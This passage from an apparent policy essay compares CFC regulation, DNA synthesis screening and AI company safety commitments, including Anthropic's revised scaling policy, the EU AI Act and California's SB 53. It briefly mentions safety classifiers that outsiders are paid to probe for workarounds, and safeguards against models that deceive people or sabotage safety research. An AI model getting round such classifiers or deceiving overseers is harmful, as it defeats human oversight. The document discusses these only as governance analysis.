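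Environmental investigators and journalists then found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019, a second team of scientists used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. Global CFC-11 emissions in 2019 were back to about their 2008 to 2012 average.

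Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air, so the people who found the breach did not need permission to enter a factory. That makes cheating on CFCs far harder to hide than a weak safeguard inside a company. Even so, the breach took about six years to be reported, and the monitoring stations were too sparse to show where the rest of the increase came from. In terms of the two-company game, the cheaters played several rounds before they were detected. They were small, little-known firms with no investment in substitutes, so the motives that had moved DuPont did not apply to them. Only a government with police powers could stop them, and China had accepted a treaty duty to do so.

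### Why DNA companies screen orders

Biologists can now order DNA from a company instead of copying it from living things. They send a sequence, the string of letters that describes a piece of DNA, and the company builds the molecule and posts it to them. This saves years of work on vaccines and crops, but it also might let someone obtain parts of a dangerous virus without having a sample of it. Researchers built poliovirus chemically in 2002. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA, and the supplier delivered it to a London flat.

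An order for synthetic DNA is the last point at which someone can examine a design before it becomes a physical substance. The supplier can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and can check that the customer is who they say they are and has a good reason to want it. The second check is necessary because a match proves little by itself, since people developing a vaccine against a virus often need pieces of that virus.

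Companies began working on DNA synthesis screening before governments did. Private entities developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the United States issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009: Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. Their announcement, reproduced in ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, mentions more than three years of consultation with the FBI and other agencies. Concern about misuse was one motive. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also point to the companies' reputations and the prospect of regulation, which had motivated the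 chemical industry too.

The consortium's protocol has five parts. Members screen the whole sequence of every gene order against a database of regulated pathogens and at least one public database. They check every customer. They keep records for eight years, reserve the right to refuse an order and report it to the authorities, and follow the relevant laws on exports and dangerous organisms. Before joining, an applicant has to show that it can screen. That is more than Responsible Care required of chemical companies at first, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) found that the consortium did not require members to be retested.

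The trade magazine GEN reported in 2009 that the consortium's five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes. In 2018 the consortium claimed about 80% of world capacity, and by 2022 it had 23 members. These are the industry's own figures, and EBRC notes that nobody knows how much DNA companies sell without screening. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have a screening process that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right if most of the other suppliers are small, and some may screen without advertising it.

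### The supplier that does not ask

Screening costs money, mostly for the staff who follow up doubtful orders, and it slows deliveries. A supplier that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster. Zakaria and colleagues call this a classic free-rider problem, because the careful suppliers pay for screening while the least careful ones determine how much protection everyone gets.

Partial participation in a voluntary code achieves less for DNA synthesis than it would have for CFCs. If producers with 80% of CFC capacity had stopped, new production would have fallen by roughly 80%, as long as nobody else expanded. But if suppliers with 80% of DNA synthesis capacity refuse a suspicious customer, that customer may still find a willing supplier among the rest. The refusals do delay the customer and may lead to a police report, but the benefit of a voluntary code rises slowly until nearly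 every supplier has joined.

Joining the consortium also doesn't guarantee that a company screens orders well. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which almost all of the suppliers approached, including most consortium members, filled orders that deserved more scrutiny. The test covered a limited number of companies, and some have since improved their systems. Still, the result is a reason for regular testing by outsiders, which the nuclear operators had and the consortium did not.

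Companies that already pay for screening therefore have a selfish reason to want a law. The American firms Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed bills that would require screening. Mehta and Hopkins welcome this support but warn of regulatory capture, since large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and could use the rules to keep newcomers out. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, argues that uniform standards are the remedy for capture. That seems right if the standard is a public test that any supplier can take, but less so if incumbents write the test. Small suppliers can also buy screening from specialised firms instead of building their own.

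### The rules in late 2026

The United States now has rules on synthetic DNA that carry penalties, though they apply mainly to researchers with federal funding. In 2024 the Biden administration required these researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement in 2025, then asked for a stricter replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

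The new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements. Suppliers must use a screening system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also send test orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that a verified system has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution.

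Much of this copies the consortium's protocol, including the eight years of records, but it also adds testing and penalties that the companies could not impose on one another. It works a little like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, because a supplier that does not screen, foreign or American, loses access to valuable customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make up 30 to 40% of the world market, and cite an estimate that the government funds about three-quarters of American life-science research.

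The incentive to screen is weaker for suppliers with few federally funded customers. If screening costs 4 units a year, a supplier that earns 10 from federally funded laboratories will pay for it, but one that earns only 2 from them will do better to drop them. The policy could divide the market into certified suppliers and others that sell to private buyers, whom nobody has to check. This is the main criticism made by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

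*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes further gaps raised by American scientists. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules on machines don't cover the many already in use, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back. A later president could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

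Two bills would go further. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require every company that sells to American customers to screen orders, with audits and test orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The other, H.R. 10197, is in the House. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in June, in an open letter that GEN reported. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and NTI was already aiming for the Congress that meets in January 2027, when sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills.

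Britain published detailed guidance for DNA suppliers in October 2024, but they are not required to follow it. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, gives ministers another year to decide whether to make the guidance law. In August, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported that ministers were considering amending existing legislation, partly because officials feared that AI models could help people design pathogens.

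The European Union has proposed the broadest rules of the three. Its Biotech Act, which the Commission put forward in December 2025, would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, require reports of suspicious orders, and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. It is not yet in force, and Mehta and Hopkins expected adoption in 2027. China, a large producer, has no national screening rules, but major Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined companies from other countries in the consortium.

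### Why a substitute made ozone easier

Once a treaty guaranteed that no rival would undercut it with CFCs, DuPont could sell a more expensive replacement to the same customers, who hardly noticed because the coolant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. A DNA supplier, by contrast, has nothing else to sell a suspicious customer it turns away. Honest customers also get no better product for the extra cost of screening, because screened DNA is the same molecule as unscreened DNA. Only companies that sell screening software could benefit as DuPont did, and they are much less powerful than DuPont was.

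A ban is also simpler to carry out than screening. CFC producers had to change their factories once, and then had no reason to return to the old chemical where the new one was established. DNA suppliers have to judge orders every day for as long as they operate, and update their databases as biology advances. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFCs, and the substitutes were even harder to make. DNA synthesis, however, is getting cheaper and spreading to benchtop machines in laboratories, so rules have to cover a growing number of sellers and owners.

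Governments needed the CFC producers mainly because only DuPont and a few others could say how soon substitutes would be ready and build the plants to make them. Once the producers had agreed, governments did most of the remaining work through trade limits, funding and deadlines. The DNA companies contributed a working screening method that regulators could adopt after seventeen years of use. These companies remain essential after a law passes because their staff do the screening. Governments have to add tests and penalties and require screening by suppliers that would never join a consortium, and they need to do this in many countries at once.

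Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has a small number of leading producers, and as in DNA synthesis, a single careless supplier could do a lot of damage. But DuPont could sell profitable replacements for CFCs that a treaty would oblige its customers to buy. An AI developer that delays a more capable model for safety has no such replacement, although rules requiring safer models could create a market for them.

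## Voluntary commitments by AI companies and how far they were kept

DuPont's promise to give up CFCs if they proved dangerous left the company to judge the evidence. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have made similar promises about their models, to the White House, at an international summit and in their own policies. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew one of the strictest, a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

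### How a promise can bind a company without a law

A public promise gives outsiders a standard for judging a company. If a developer has promised to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, a journalist who finds that it skipped the tests doesn't have to argue that testing matters. Employees can also hold their managers to the promise. Lawmakers may later copy it, knowing that companies have found it workable, as the US government did with the DNA companies' screening protocol. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that companies can try different ways of keeping a promise and follow the same practice in countries with different laws.

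A company is more likely to keep a promise if it expects to lose more by breaking it. In the two-company game described earlier, a company earns 6 if both companies take care and 9 if it races against a careful rival. Suppose it has promised to take care and would lose 5 in staff, customers and goodwill if others discovered a breach. If the chance of discovery is 80%, the expected loss is 4. Racing is then worth 5, less than the 6 from taking care, so the company keeps its promise.

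Vague wording weakens a promise because the company can dispute whether it broke the promise. Self-assessment has a similar effect, since outsiders see only what the company chooses to report. If the chance of discovery falls to 40%, racing is worth 7 and the company does better to break its promise. It does better still if it can revise the promise first. If it loses 1 from bad publicity over the revision, it can then race and end up with 8. Without a legal penalty, the loss of 5 for a broken promise depends entirely on how much staff and customers care.

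Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a stricter test. A company is accountable only if outsiders can see what it does and an independent body can both make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. Rost compares six arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and American courts' use of sentencing software, and considers the AI laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Rost includes them because he thinks they govern the most capable models in practice.

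### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward people who reported flaws, help the public recognise AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until laws on the same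 subjects came into force.

The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that was catching up could therefore launch several new models before the commitments applied to any of them. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which largely closed this gap. But the White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

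In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Most of the leading American developers signed again, joined by companies outside the White House group, including Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

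The Seoul promise was more demanding than anything the companies had promised the White House, because keeping it could require a company to give up a product. But each company set its own limits, and nobody had the authority to rule that it had crossed them.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

To find out whether companies had kept the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently answered every question for all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company's score is the share of its answers that were yes.

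The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the rest scored above two-thirds.) They averaged only 34% on rewards for reporting flaws, which is odd because such rewards work only if people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

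Some of the high scores mean little. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies passed by default because they made no models that produce either. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also largely don't develop their own models. Scores could be too generous as well. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnership with the child-safety organisation Thorn, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The wording was so broad that the researchers gave credit for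 any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct contradicted it.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies, but they are also the companies with the most money and public attention. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, raised the same doubt about who joins and why. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, six months after making a commitment, what they did to keep it, which would make any change in behaviour easier to see.

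Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a more recent audit of safety practices in general, including those of some companies that signed only in Seoul. xAI and Mistral received failing grades, as did the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Mistral came last, although it is based in the EU, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company can also abandon a policy it set for itself without breaking any law, and the reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models but had gradually reversed these bans since 2024.

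Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's argument that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable defence when a bank or a hospital adapts a model to its own needs, but a poor one against misuse, because somebody who wants a dangerous model can leave the controls out. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk, so its grades reflect a view about which precautions matter.

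### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, an AI developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Supporters of this voluntary approach had hoped it would provide a foundation for laws, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits the frameworks with doing so in California, New York and the EU.

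The example below, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), shows how the parts work together. It comes from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons.

1. *Capability threshold.* Anthropic describes the ability that would call for stronger protection. Here it is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
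2. *Evaluation.* Staff and outside experts test whether a model has this ability. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing does not prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
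3. *Required safeguard.* Because the tests left room for doubt, Anthropic treated the threshold as crossed and in May 2025 activated a set of protections called ASL-3. Separate programs, known as classifiers, check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and takes precautions against theft of the weights.
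4. *Decision.* Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a report on the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the protections are adequate and what to do next. They then share the report with the board and with a trust that has a role in governing the company.

The policy has affected Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better classifiers to meet its own standard. The classifiers have also lost Anthropic some business. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei has said that biologists joke about how strict they are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

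The last step is the weak point because the people who decide whether a model is safe enough also run the company that sells it. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if a model could roughly double the speed of AI progress and the published report omits too much for readers to judge the risk themselves. The company also commissions a yearly outside check that covers whether it followed its own procedures but not whether the results were safe. Similarly, the chemical industry's auditors certified management practices without measuring emissions.

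Anthropic can also change the policy with its board's approval, and had done so four more times by 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two other thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for developing new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Revisions are sensible when the science changes quickly, but outsiders have to compare successive versions to find out whether a promise has become weaker.

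### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than the company could comply with its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A rewrite in October 2024 made the safeguards less prescriptive but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This commitment applied regardless of how careful Anthropic's rivals were.

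Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to implement whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is largest for the most capable models. If a model could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that not even users backed by a powerful state could cause a catastrophe by using it or stealing its weights. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and tests of the model's behaviour. These measures would be useful, but Anthropic could carry out all of them, conclude that the model's weights were still easy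 to steal, and continue.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that the tests were ambiguous. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alert other companies and governments, but it could not say with confidence that any model had done so. The second is that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about safety. The third is that one company may be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic adds that it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

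The collective action problem underlies these reasons, and Anthropic names it in the policy itself. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

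The argument about ambiguous tests is weaker than the other two. It explains why the old policy failed to persuade other companies, but it does not justify letting Anthropic continue when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. In 2025 the company responded to the same kind of uncertainty by adding safeguards. The argument about impossible safeguards is stronger. A company that promises to pause until it meets a standard nobody can meet is in effect promising to leave the field, and few people would expect it to keep that promise.

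### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise with several that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

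A careful player in a stag hunt behaves similarly, cooperating once assured that the others will. But neither promise to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several developers are months apart and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it concedes that it will often have too little information to tell. Outsiders with access to several companies could supply some of that information. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the September 2026 White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

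A further clause concerns *marginal risk*, the danger that one company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. It lets Anthropic argue that it should proceed despite high overall risk because its own contribution is small. Anthropic must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must also approve the report. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a related clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

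Marginal-risk arguments can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad collective decision. Suppose five developers each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer holds back, the chance is still about 7.8%. Each developer can truthfully say that most of the danger would exist without its model, but if all five proceed for that reason, the full 9.6% risk remains.

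The argument fits some dangers better than others. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model may add little, just as one careless DNA supplier can make the precautions of many others ineffective. But if the danger is that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, each new model is another chance for something to go wrong, so a rival's carelessness doesn't excuse a company's own. Anthropic's clause doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the company's reports assess each kind of threat separately.

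### The critics' case and Amodei's answer

Critics reacted harshly in February. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every AI company's safety promises worthless. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, argued that the policy had always been a "veneer of safety" that concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing products, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. If she is right, the public lost little in February, because the promise had never addressed the harms people were already suffering.

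The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that a developer holding back alone would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. But it also wrote that looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

By November the center had become much more critical of Anthropic. On the 18th, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. The signatories also accuse the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests, and they conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's announcement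 specifically cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible, also signed. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing on what it should have done, and Verdon probably would not want it to pause. The word "quietly" is also unfair to the February revision, because Anthropic announced it in a public post and gave its reasons.

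Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine objections to Anthropic's recent conduct. Two were that Anthropic had made the February revision and that it had written a second, weaker framework for complying with the law, which he said placed no binding limits on models used only inside the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility but conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other matters on the list better.

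Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but disadvantaged the company. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, the month it dropped the promise to pause. Until June, it gave access only to a few organisations that protect computer systems against attack. It released the models generally once it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei estimated that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices in these decisions, but suspects that in several cases it had little choice because of other considerations, some of them not public.

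In his essay of 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Amodei went further in some respects, announcing the six-week delay in training and the pause in general releases described earlier. But he also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Much like DuPont's promise, this one is conditional, and the company decides whether the condition has been met.

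### A broken promise, or a cost too high for one company

Anthropic did not literally breach its policy. It had always described the policy as open to revision, and it changed the terms before they applied. In February it wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while reckless rivals carried on. But a promise to stop is useful mainly because it holds when the company has strong reasons to continue. If the company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, outsiders learn from it only what the company currently expects to do. People who took a job at Anthropic or trusted it because of the old wording had reason to feel let down. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commitment in Seoul not to develop models whose risks it could not keep within limits.

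Anthropic changed its policy without having tried a long pause, so its decision can't prove that no company can sustain restraint alone. Its later conduct shows that it can sustain a short pause, since it held back Mythos for about four months and still had the top-scoring public model in December. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand at the time of its stock market filing. A pause of a year or more would have been harder to sustain, because Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and competitors could probably have overtaken it well before the year was out.

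Restraint by one company also appears to have some value, though cooperation has much more. In Gan's illustrative model, one laboratory that slowed down alone achieved about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe assumes that its safety research and its influence on other companies outweigh the danger it adds by competing. That may be true, but Anthropic is poorly placed to judge it impartially.

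The delays that Anthropic has chosen since February do not fully replace the promise it gave up. In the economic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one company convincingly commits to going slowly. A delay that the company can end at any time gives them much less reason to do so. It also gives employees and regulators little advance knowledge of what Anthropic will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. A company can also delay releases while speeding up development. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year before.

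Anthropic's conduct towards lawmakers is better evidence of its motives than the wording of its policy. If the company dropped its promise only because it would have had to stop alone, it should welcome a law that would make every company stop. The record is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed, and his November essay proposes legal limits on the speed of AI development. But Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden parts of state law. In Calvin's reading, the bill would have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

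Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and added an exception for cases in which a competitor had passed the same threshold without adequate safeguards. Outside reviewers could have decided whether the exception applied, so that a pause would end once it was clearly pointless and Anthropic would not be the only judge of that. But the reviewers would have needed access to the competitor's models as well as Anthropic's, and no company can grant access to a rival's models.

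## Laws that bind AI developers and what they leave to companies

A government can demand access to the models of every developer it regulates, including rivals that would not let each other's reviewers in. The European Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that turn some of frontier developers' earlier promises into legal duties.

### What a law adds to a promise

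A voluntary commitment covers only the companies that make it. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, but Euronews (2025) noted that it would still have to comply with the AI Act. A company can also rewrite its own policy when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February, but it cannot rewrite a law. Officials can also use a law to make a company hand over documents it does not want to share.

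In the two-company game, a fine deters racing only if the expected fine exceeds the 3 that a company gains by racing against a careful rival. A fine of 4 is enough if the chance of discovery is 80%, but it has to be above 7.5 if the chance is 40%. Regulators who see little of what happens inside a company therefore need heavier fines than regulators with good access.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

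The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. All providers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test the models, secure them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

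Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives guidance on these duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider, and its chapter on safety and security is for the most advanced models. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), signing is voluntary but gives a company legal certainty that others lack. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it obeys the Act, while any other provider has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", in the words of the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

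Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI appear on the European Commission's list of signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose AI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed, according to the page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). If the code does go beyond the Act, Meta can lawfully do less than the signatories, but it has to persuade the regulator case by case that it complies.

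The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to fix it and have it taken off the European market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

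The EU's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act by requesting information from companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September and puts the number of recipients above 30. The office may struggle to check the answers because its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By comparison, the American nuclear operators' association sends about twenty people to inspect a single site.

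### California's SB 53

California instead has each company write most of its own rules and can punish it for breaking them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. In it, the company must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. When it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic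 risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The law forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

This is co-regulation. The legislature explained in the bill that it chose this approach because the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them were telling the public enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. The EU's code also has signatories write a safety framework, but outside experts decided what it must contain, whereas SB 53 leaves the content largely to the company.

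SB 53 still lets a company weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law then holds the company only to the new version. Enforcing these commitments also gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to breach.

An early dispute showed how much depends on a company's own wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. The model had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, according to Fortune (2026). Before 2026 such a dispute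 would have been about the company's reputation rather than a possible breach of law. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so the Midas Project could not ask a court to settle the dispute.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes. If a company has a 40% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most $400,000, less than a frontier developer might gain by skipping one expensive test. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a public lawsuit would also hurt a company's reputation.

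In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law does not require an outside audit, which could show whether companies comply. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

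### New York, Illinois and the dispute over federal law

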